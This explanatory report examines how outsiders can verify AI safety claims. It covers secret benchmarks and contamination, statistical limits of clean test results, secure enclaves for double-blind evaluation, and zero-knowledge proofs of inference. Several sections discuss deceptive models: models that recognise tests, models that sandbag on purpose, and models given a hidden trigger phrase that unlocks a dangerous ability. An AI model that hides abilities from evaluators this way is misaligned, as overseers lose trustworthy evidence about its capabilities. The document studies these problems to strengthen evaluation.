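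Whether knowledge the model picked up in training makes a score misleading depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter that the model learned how to help from published papers. But if the claim is that the model can't find *new* software flaws, a solution it remembers from an old bug report is weak evidence for or against the claim.

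### What the FrontierMath holdout could detect

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024. Epoch later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the contributing mathematicians had not known the details.

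In the online discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's side said a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the material. One reader replied that Epoch should get the agreement in writing.

Epoch also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. Epoch could therefore compare a model's results on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had with its results on those OpenAI didn't have. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

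| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the first column. In Tier 4 they did much worse on those problems, perhaps because the held-out problems were easier. GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the first-column problems in Tiers 1–3, but Epoch found neither of that model's differences statistically significant.

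The comparison is good evidence against wholesale memorisation but much weaker evidence against a modest advantage, because the holdout has only 53 problems. With 237 problems in the other group, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points, so a real inflation of 10 points could easily go undetected.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were not secret. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, with 500 coding tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code and has to write a fix, which automatic tests check. The original fixes are public too, so any developer that trains on open-source code may train on the answers.

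In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem from memory. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number.

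Many of the automatic tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests accepted only fixes that used a function name the task description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the full set. A model that hadn't seen the problems in training would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass, because training had exposed them to the unstated requirements. As scores approached 84%, further gains increasingly reflected what a model had seen in training.

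CAISI used both this test and a private one, PortBench, in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. PortBench requires a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud machines, so it didn't have to send DeepSeek the questions.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
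| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GPT-5.4 mini dropped by 32 points and DeepSeek by 30, and PortBench may be harder than the public test, so DeepSeek's drop isn't clear evidence of contamination. It is safer to conclude that the public test no longer separated strong models from weaker ones.

The choice of tests also affected the results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which CAISI chose before seeing any results, the model performed as well as an American model released eight months earlier.

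### Hidden tests of dangerous abilities

Governments also build their own tests of dangerous abilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. AISI gave the range stronger security than an earlier one and did not plant a way in, so no intended solution could leak. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

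The successes show that the two Astra models have the ability. How strongly GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that it lacks the ability depends partly on how many attempts it had.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how easily a short test could miss a capability. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

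### What a clean set of trials proves

The number of trials puts a limit on how reassuring a clean result can be. Call any outcome that would count against the safety claim a failure. In a safeguard test, this means that the model gave forbidden help. In a test for a dangerous ability, it means that the model succeeded at the task. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

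(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A system that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of nearly 1%. That might be acceptable for a filter against rude language, but it would hardly be acceptable for one that blocks help with biological weapons.

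Kimi K3 is a real example. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 7%. The most capable models managed it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, so Kimi K3 was clearly weaker on this test. But at a 7% success rate, an attacker with 40 similar targets would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

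The bound relies on three assumptions. First, the questions must represent what the model will meet in use. This is doubtful for safeguards, because attackers search for unusual requests that testers overlooked. Second, the trials must be independent. If 300 questions are really 10 requests with 30 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, there are only 10 independent trials and the bound is 26%. Third, the model must behave the same way in the test as in use.

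A deceptive model breaks the last assumption directly. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour, so the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

If the model recognises 90% of 300 trials, the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, however many trials the verifier adds. The trials are also not independent, because the clean results all have the same cause, the model's recognition of the test. And the questions are no longer representative if the model waits for a situation that no test includes.

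Keeping the questions secret from the developer does little to stop the model from recognising that it is being tested. The model still has to read the questions, and one about dangerous chemistry may look like a test even if the model has never seen it before.

### Who checks the questions?

Outsiders can't judge the quality of secret questions, so they have to trust the verifier's competence as well as its honesty.

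Even a careful verifier can badly misjudge its own test, as happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Scores rose across the board, though the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The old scores had therefore understated what models could do, and such errors in a test for a dangerous ability would make a model look safer than it is.

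Publishing the problems might have exposed the errors sooner, but would not have guaranteed that. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI announced the results of its audit.

Secrecy also makes conflicting results harder to resolve. OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores for o3 differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Readers who have neither the problems nor OpenAI's setup can't tell which explanation is right.

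A verifier can give outsiders something to check without revealing the whole test. Epoch has published twelve FrontierMath problems and the prompt it gives models. Such a sample is most informative if the verifier picks it at random, since hand-picked problems may be better than the rest. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores before relying on its own setup, which helped rule out a configuration error. A second group of experts could review the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement, and ideally would not depend on the first group for money or future work.

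Releasing the questions after the test allows the most thorough check, but it isn't always safe for subjects such as biological weapons. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of security-sensitive tasks or redacting parts of them. A verifier can't reuse a question it has released, so it has to keep paying experts to write new ones. OpenAI has such tasks written privately for another of its benchmarks, and calls the approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

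## Can a secure enclave test a model while both sides keep their secrets?

If a developer handed over its model's weights, an evaluator could test the model without sending secret questions through the developer's interface, but someone could then copy or leak the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a closed frontier model's weights so that the evaluator could keep a benchmark secret.

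A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, might let both sides keep their secrets. Its hardware isolation should stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing what is inside. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and only a result that both have agreed to release comes out.

### How an enclave works

The operator of an ordinary cloud computer can see everything that runs on it. An enclave runs as a separate virtual computer that the rest of the machine cannot reach into. It has no working keyboard, screen or remote login, so an administrator can't simply sign in and inspect what is running.

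The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, because isolation alone wouldn't stop someone from opening the machine and reading its memory chips. The processor creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. No software can read the key from the hardware.

Both sides also need to know which program the enclave is running. As the software loads, the enclave computes a hash of each layer, from the firmware up to the test program.

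Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check these measurements. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to make a signing key. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. Whoever requests the report supplies a random number that must appear in it, so the operator can't pass off an old report as new. The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The developer and the evaluator encrypt their files with that key, so only this enclave, running this software, can open them.

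A hash is only useful to someone who knows which program it belongs to. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Someone also has to read the code, because a program that sent the questions to the developer could still have a valid attestation.

Trask and colleagues explain how both sides can keep their secrets with the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, outputs the richer person's name and then deletes everything. They check that an enclave is running that program, and only then send their balances. Testing an AI model is harder because the code may itself contain trade secrets that the developer doesn't want the evaluator to read.

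### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that covers a model from the test to the customer. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The rest happens in four steps.

1. The developer may prepare the model. It checks an enclave's attestation, encrypts the model and uploads it. The enclave shrinks the model by storing its weights less precisely, which engineers call quantisation, so that it will fit into the memory available for the audit. The enclave then signs a statement that the smaller model came from the original.
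2. A fresh enclave runs the audit. The developer and the auditor each check its attestation, then upload the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, a walled-off area where neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system.
3. The enclave publishes one overall score, with an attestation, in a public log and shuts down.
4. Another enclave serves users. The developer loads the model, and the enclave stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the reply with a new signature.

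The signatures bind different things together at each stage.

| Stage | What the signature covers, besides the enclave's own software |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Hash of the original model; hash of the smaller model |
| Audit | Hash of the tested model; hash of the test code and questions; the score |
| Use | Hash of the model; the user's prompt; the reply; the audit score |

The audit row has a discrepancy. Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation binds the score to the model and the test, but their pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the score separately. A system built exactly from the pseudocode would prove that this test ran on this model, but someone could replace the score. To fix this, the enclave only has to sign the score together with the hashes.

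The last step guards against the developer testing one model and selling another, which a secret test can't prevent on its own. If the signatures check out, the user knows the reply came from the model that earned the published score. But the company also has to serve its customers from enclaves, and it has to repeat the audit after every update, because even a tiny change to the weights produces a new hash.

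The signature from the preparation step proves that the smaller model came from the larger one, but not that they behave alike. If shrinking a model made it worse at biology, a test of the smaller version would make the full model look safer than it is.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's secure enclave service, which cannot use the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run large models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with weights stored at 4-bit precision. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, summarising and toxic language, and compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a GPU running the model at 16-bit precision.

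| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself doesn't seem to have affected accuracy, since a difference of 1.2 points on 500 questions is well within chance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower score compared with the GPU to the reduced precision and a shorter limit on the text the model could process at once. Many of the lost points came from answers the scoring program couldn't parse. Excluding those answers, the enclave's accuracy was 57.4%.

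The paper's headline figures are easy to misread. It gives the cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, which sounds like two comparisons with the enclave. In the table, 2.2 is the enclave compared with an ordinary processor, and 21.7 is the ordinary processor compared with the GPU. To compare the enclave with the GPU, the two have to be multiplied:

2.2 × 21.7 ≈ 48

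The prices give the same ratio, since $5.80 / $0.12 is about 48. Most of this gap comes from using the wrong kind of chip. The enclave ran only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor and cost twice as much mainly because it needed a larger rented machine.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. A test that generated a million tokens would cost $58 in the enclave, which any evaluator could afford, but it would take more than six days, compared with under an hour and a half on the GPU. The enclave's limited memory also rules out frontier models, which are far larger than Llama-3.1-8B.

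### Enclaves on modern GPUs

Newer GPUs can be part of an enclave, which removes most of this performance loss. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput (the amount of text a system produces in a given time) on NVIDIA's H100. The loss shrank as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss, but the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in an enclave.

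Results for Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation, vary more. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that GPU calculations ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but the whole system lost 13–27% of its throughput. The loss came from moving data between the protected processor and the protected GPU. Each transfer adds a fixed delay, and ordinary software makes many small transfers because they are normally fast. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of the main tests. A better loading program cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

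In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential computing reduced performance by only about 1.5% when they ran a 229-billion-parameter model on four well-configured GPUs. With poor configurations, the loss was 30–40%. They assumed that the security worked and measured only how much it reduced performance. Both teams work for confidential computing companies, but even their worst figures would be tolerable for a safety test. At a 40% loss, a test that normally takes ten hours would take about seventeen.

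Model size is a more serious limit. Eight of the GPUs that Asad and Grunseid used have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total, enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Larger models may need several machines, and Trask and colleagues describe enclaves that span many machines as the next milestone.

Even within one machine, the attestation may not cover everything. Yin and Wang report that a customer renting some of a machine's GPUs can't yet verify the software that controls the switches connecting them, or how those switches route data.

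### Pilots with OpenMined

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, open-source software that lets organisations run computations on each other's data without seeing it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. The trial used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

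The team wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on what to run. Each side provided a made-up version of its files so a researcher could write the test without seeing the real ones. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

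Tests with real secrets came two years later. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without Google seeing their questions or the outsiders seeing the model's weights. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, ran one of the tests with prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test, with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

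Google's code for running the model was itself confidential, so the evaluator couldn't read it to check that it wouldn't leak data. OpenMined's method lets either side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave. A program checks that the hidden code uses only those functions, so the evaluator can trust it without reading it.

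The Gemini pilot didn't fully achieve this. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code or rely on the list for the rest, because rewriting the code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, although the source code is public.

Google also signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break it. In this pilot, the cloud provider was also the developer, which was not supposed to see the questions. The 2024 trial separated these roles better by using Microsoft's cloud and attestation services from Microsoft and NVIDIA. But a company like Google would have to put its weights on a competitor's machines to do the same.

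Trask and colleagues reported no scores from the Gemini tests, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about the model's safety. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial had not protected either side's real secrets, but the Gemini pilot did. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a US government agreement with OpenMined for joint research on testing models when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential.

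### Proving that a safeguard ran

An enclave can also support a claim about a safeguard. A company might advertise a filter that checks every answer, then switch it off to save money, and its customers couldn't tell. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a particular filter was running.

The filter, or guardrail, is part of a public program that passes messages between the user and the company's private AI agent. An enclave loads and hashes this program before adding the agent, so the agent's design stays secret. When a user asks for proof, the chip signs the program's hash together with a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user can then check that the reply passed through the advertised filter.

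Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the filter's code, a byte of the signed report and the text of the reply, and verification detected each change. The filters and the agent took 25–38% longer to run inside an enclave than outside, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, or under $5 a day, which is 18.5 times as much as a basic machine that could run the agent without an enclave.

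They warn against treating proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. One of the filters they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. If 100 unsafe replies went through a filter like that, about 46 would reach users with valid proof that the filter had checked them. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest company can also practise on its own copy until it finds a way past it. The agent might also tamper with the filter from inside the enclave if the program around it has a security flaw.

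The proof also didn't cover the agent's underlying model (GPT-5.1) or Llama Guard 3, because both ran on outside services. The attestation could show that the program sent its requests to those services, but users had to trust the services to run the right models.

The proof therefore supports a claim that the company took a particular step, much like a process statement but far harder to fake.

### What an outsider still has to trust

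Every attestation depends on the chip maker. If the secrets in the chips leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to certify them, someone could forge an attestation. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use them against one evaluator. Zero-knowledge proofs don't rely on trusted hardware, but they are much slower.

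Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks and to side channels, which are indirect clues, such as how long a calculation takes, that reveal something about the data. Researchers have repeatedly extracted information from enclaves or interfered with them, and manufacturers have responded with fixes. A verifier can refuse attestations from versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect against flaws nobody has reported. In large groups of GPUs, the timing of communication may add new side channels.

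Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker who wanted to forge all three results would succeed only if all three were broken, which has a probability of

0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

But one broken enclave is enough to leak the model or the questions, and the chance of at least one is

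1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A developer worried about theft and a regulator worried about cheating could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to use one enclave or three.

The test code needs as much scrutiny as the hardware. If the code marks correct answers as wrong, the enclave will sign the wrong score. Even code that scores answers correctly might leak secrets through its output. A dishonest evaluator could write a test that hides pieces of the model's weights in a long results file. This is a good reason to release only one overall score. The Gemini pilot released the model's full answers to AVERI, which improved the test but also gave the evaluator more information about the model.

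An enclave also can't show whether a test was worth running. The public sees a hash of the questions, a hash of the model and a score, and all of these will verify even if the questions are too easy or cover the wrong part of biology. The score doesn't show whether other tests went badly, either. Attestable Audits makes such tests harder to hide, because each enclave publishes an attestation when it starts, and an audit that started but never produced a score would look suspicious. But that first attestation doesn't identify the model, so outsiders might not know whose audit was missing.

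### If the model inside is sandbagging

Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform among the problems with current audits, but their protocol has no step for detecting them. If a model gives wrong answers on purpose, the enclave will sign an accurate record of those answers.

Attestation does help if the *developer* trains one copy to fail the test and sells another, because the two copies' hashes won't match. This protection depends on the last step of Attestable Audits, in which users check that they are talking to the tested model. The double-blind procedure that Trask and colleagues describe ends when the enclave releases the result, so it lacks this check.

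A developer could also deceive testers by training the model it sells to show a dangerous ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The tested and released models would be the same file, and all the signatures would be valid. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't help either, because the model would hide the ability on any question that lacked the phrase.

The earlier invented example gives an idea of how much attestation helps. In it, the outsider started at 80% confidence, thorough elicitation cut the pass rate of dangerous models to 10%, and one in ten developers with a false claim substituted a harmless model. Attestation prevents the substitution. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models sandbag so well that they pass 95% of the time despite thorough elicitation.

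| | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbagging, no attestation | 5.1 | about 95% |
| No sandbagging, with attestation | 9.5 | about 97% |
| Half sandbag, no attestation | 1.7 | about 87% |
| Half sandbag, with attestation | 1.8 | about 88% |

Attestation nearly doubles the strength of the evidence when there is no sandbagging, but makes almost no difference when there is, because most false passes then come from the right model deliberately underperforming on the right test.

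An enclave might still help evaluators look for sandbagging. Developers are reluctant to let outsiders retrain a model or study its internal activity, since both usually require access to the weights. An evaluator's program could do either inside an enclave without the weights leaving it, provided the developer approved the code and both sides limited what the program could output. The prototype and the pilots only collected and scored models' answers, so nobody has shown that this works for a closed frontier model.

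It could also be slow. Evaluators who suspect that a model is performing below its ability usually run a test, read the results and adjust their approach. If both sides had to approve every new version of the code, and each approval took as long as the one in 2024, twenty versions would take more than nine hours of joint meetings.

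## What do cryptographic proofs show about a model, and what do they leave out?

Unlike an enclave's attestation, a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without anyone having to trust a chip maker. But producing the proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, that ties someone to a particular model or file without revealing it. Suppose Alice wants to prove after an election that she predicted the winner, while keeping her prediction secret until then. She writes down the candidate's name followed by a long random number and publishes a hash of the text. After the election she reveals the text, and anyone can hash it and compare. She can't switch candidates, because finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible.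 Nobody can discover her prediction early by hashing each candidate's name, because they don't know the random number.

A developer can commit to a model's weights in a similar way. But it wants to keep the weights secret permanently, so it can't reveal them later to settle a dispute. It needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs.

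A well-known example uses two balls that look identical to Bob, who is colour-blind. Alice tells him that one is red and the other green. Bob holds the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million (1/2^20). Repeated correct answers therefore convince Bob that the colours differ, but he never learns which ball is red.

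Unpredictable questions can also expose wrong arithmetic. Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose Alice claims that *A* × *B* = *D*, where a semicolon starts a new row:

*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *D* = [19 22; 43 50]

Bob picks two random numbers, say *r* = (3, 10), and calculates both sides:

*A*(*Br*) = *A*(75, 101) = (277, 629)

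*Dr* = (277, 629)

If Alice had written 23 instead of 22, *Dr* would have been (287, 629), and Bob would have caught the error. When he draws his numbers from a range of billions, a wrong table almost never passes. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, his check takes roughly 1,700 times fewer multiplications than multiplying *A* by *B* himself.

Practical systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and mask the numbers to keep them secret. Instead of answering Bob's live questions, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the hash as the next random question, so it can't simply choose an easy one. This lets anyone check the finished proof later.

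### How FlashProve works

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype from the company's Frontier Red Team and outside collaborators. It proves statements of this form:

*the weights behind commitment C, given input x, produce output y*

More exactly, the provider proves that it knows weights *W* that match *C*, and that running a published procedure *F* on *W* and *x* gives *y*. The checker sees *C*, *x*, *y* and *F*, which includes the model's architecture. The weights and all intermediate calculations stay secret.

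孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, describes the steps in the technical report:

1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them.
2. It answers a request as usual and sends the reply immediately.
3. Separate hardware later repeats the calculation from a complete record of the request. It writes down each multiplication, rounding step and other operation, and builds a proof that they follow the rules and use the committed weights.
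4. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without a GPU or a copy of the model.

Because the proof comes after the reply, a customer may act on a tampered answer before finding out. Proving every answer before sending it would be safer, but the customer would have to wait.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main results.

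| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving hardware | One H100 GPU, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of main memory |
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking time | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

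Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token. FlashProve therefore has to prove calculations with about 17 billion parameters per token instead of 400 billion. It also proves that the model selected the right experts, without revealing which ones.

Batching also reduces the proving time per request. According to 孙, one request takes about 58 seconds to prove alone, but 24 take about 223 seconds together. Batches of 64 reached 123 tokens per second, but *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that this setting is unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory, according to the project's own guide.

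The overhead of 72 to 94 times is relative to prefill, the stage in which a model reads a whole request at once. Writing a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead relative to a long reply would probably be smaller.

The only earlier proof of the same model came from a system called VerInf. On a small desktop machine, it needed 14.3 hours to produce a 93.6 GB proof for 1,000 tokens, and checking the proof took another 17.7 hours. The two tests used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the times aren't directly comparable. But FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller, so sending one to a customer is realistic.

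### What the proof doesn't check

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, or roughly 700 to 800 English words. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the one right after the prompt. The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, so a batch of 24 proofs checked only 24 output tokens in 223 seconds.

The team also tried checking every token of a reply. 孙 reports that this took no measurably longer and covered about 39 reply tokens per second. However, Solberg (2026), who describes a competing system in *Sable*, points out that this option uses a looser rule than requiring every token to be the model's top choice.

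FlashProve doesn't check sampling, either. Chatbots usually pick each token at random from several likely candidates, and under the looser rule a dishonest provider seems to have some freedom to choose the tokens it prefers. The provider can also cut a reply short, and the proof will still verify for the shorter reply. A developer might use this to stop a model's answer just before the dangerous part and so lower the model's score on a test.

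The model in the proof also differs from the one that normally runs. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, and the results can change slightly with the hardware and the order of the calculations. FlashProve replaces these calculations with exact integer ones. Solberg reports that the integer version's top choice differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If these differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout with a probability of only

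0.932^100 ≈ 0.1%

even at the lower rate. The provider can serve the integer model and accept some loss of accuracy, or serve the usual model and accept that an honest reply may fail the strict check. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that these failures could also leak information, because whether the provider can produce a proof depends on the model's hidden calculations.

Sable and FlashProve-Next each remove some of these limits but have others.

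| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one proof covers | One output token by default | The whole reply, including sampling and where it stopped | Random samples of the calculations and output tokens |
| Model it covers | Integer version | Integer version | The floating-point model as served |
| Keeps weights secret | Yes | No | Designed to, but part of the security argument is unfinished |

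Solberg proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, using about 6.4 cents of GPU time. Sequences of up to 16,384 tokens took under seven minutes. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and around 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Song avoids the integer model by checking random parts of the real calculation, with a tolerance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, *k* random samples catch it with probability

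1 − (1 − σ)^*k*

At the default setting, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the work or half of the tokens are wrong. A provider could use a cheaper model for 49% of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering both thresholds to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. Song considers the default adequate against common forms of cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model. The largest full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

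### Gaps between the paper, the formal proof and the code

FlashProve's security also depends on its software, which Claude helped build. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, explains that Claude's design choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. These guarantees include soundness, meaning a provider can't get a false statement accepted, and zero knowledge, meaning the proof doesn't leak the weights.

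But the design exists as a paper, a protocol written in Lean and running code, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they describe the intended guarantees.

The team wrote two verifiers to narrow the gap. One is a slow program written in Lean, with a formal proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use, which has no such proof but agreed with the slow one on every test. A cautious regulator could use the slow verifier on a random sample of proofs.

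The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights, so the developer bears most of the risk from such bugs.

FlashProve aims for 128-bit security, which means that a forger would need around 2^128 attempts. Software bugs are a much more realistic worry.

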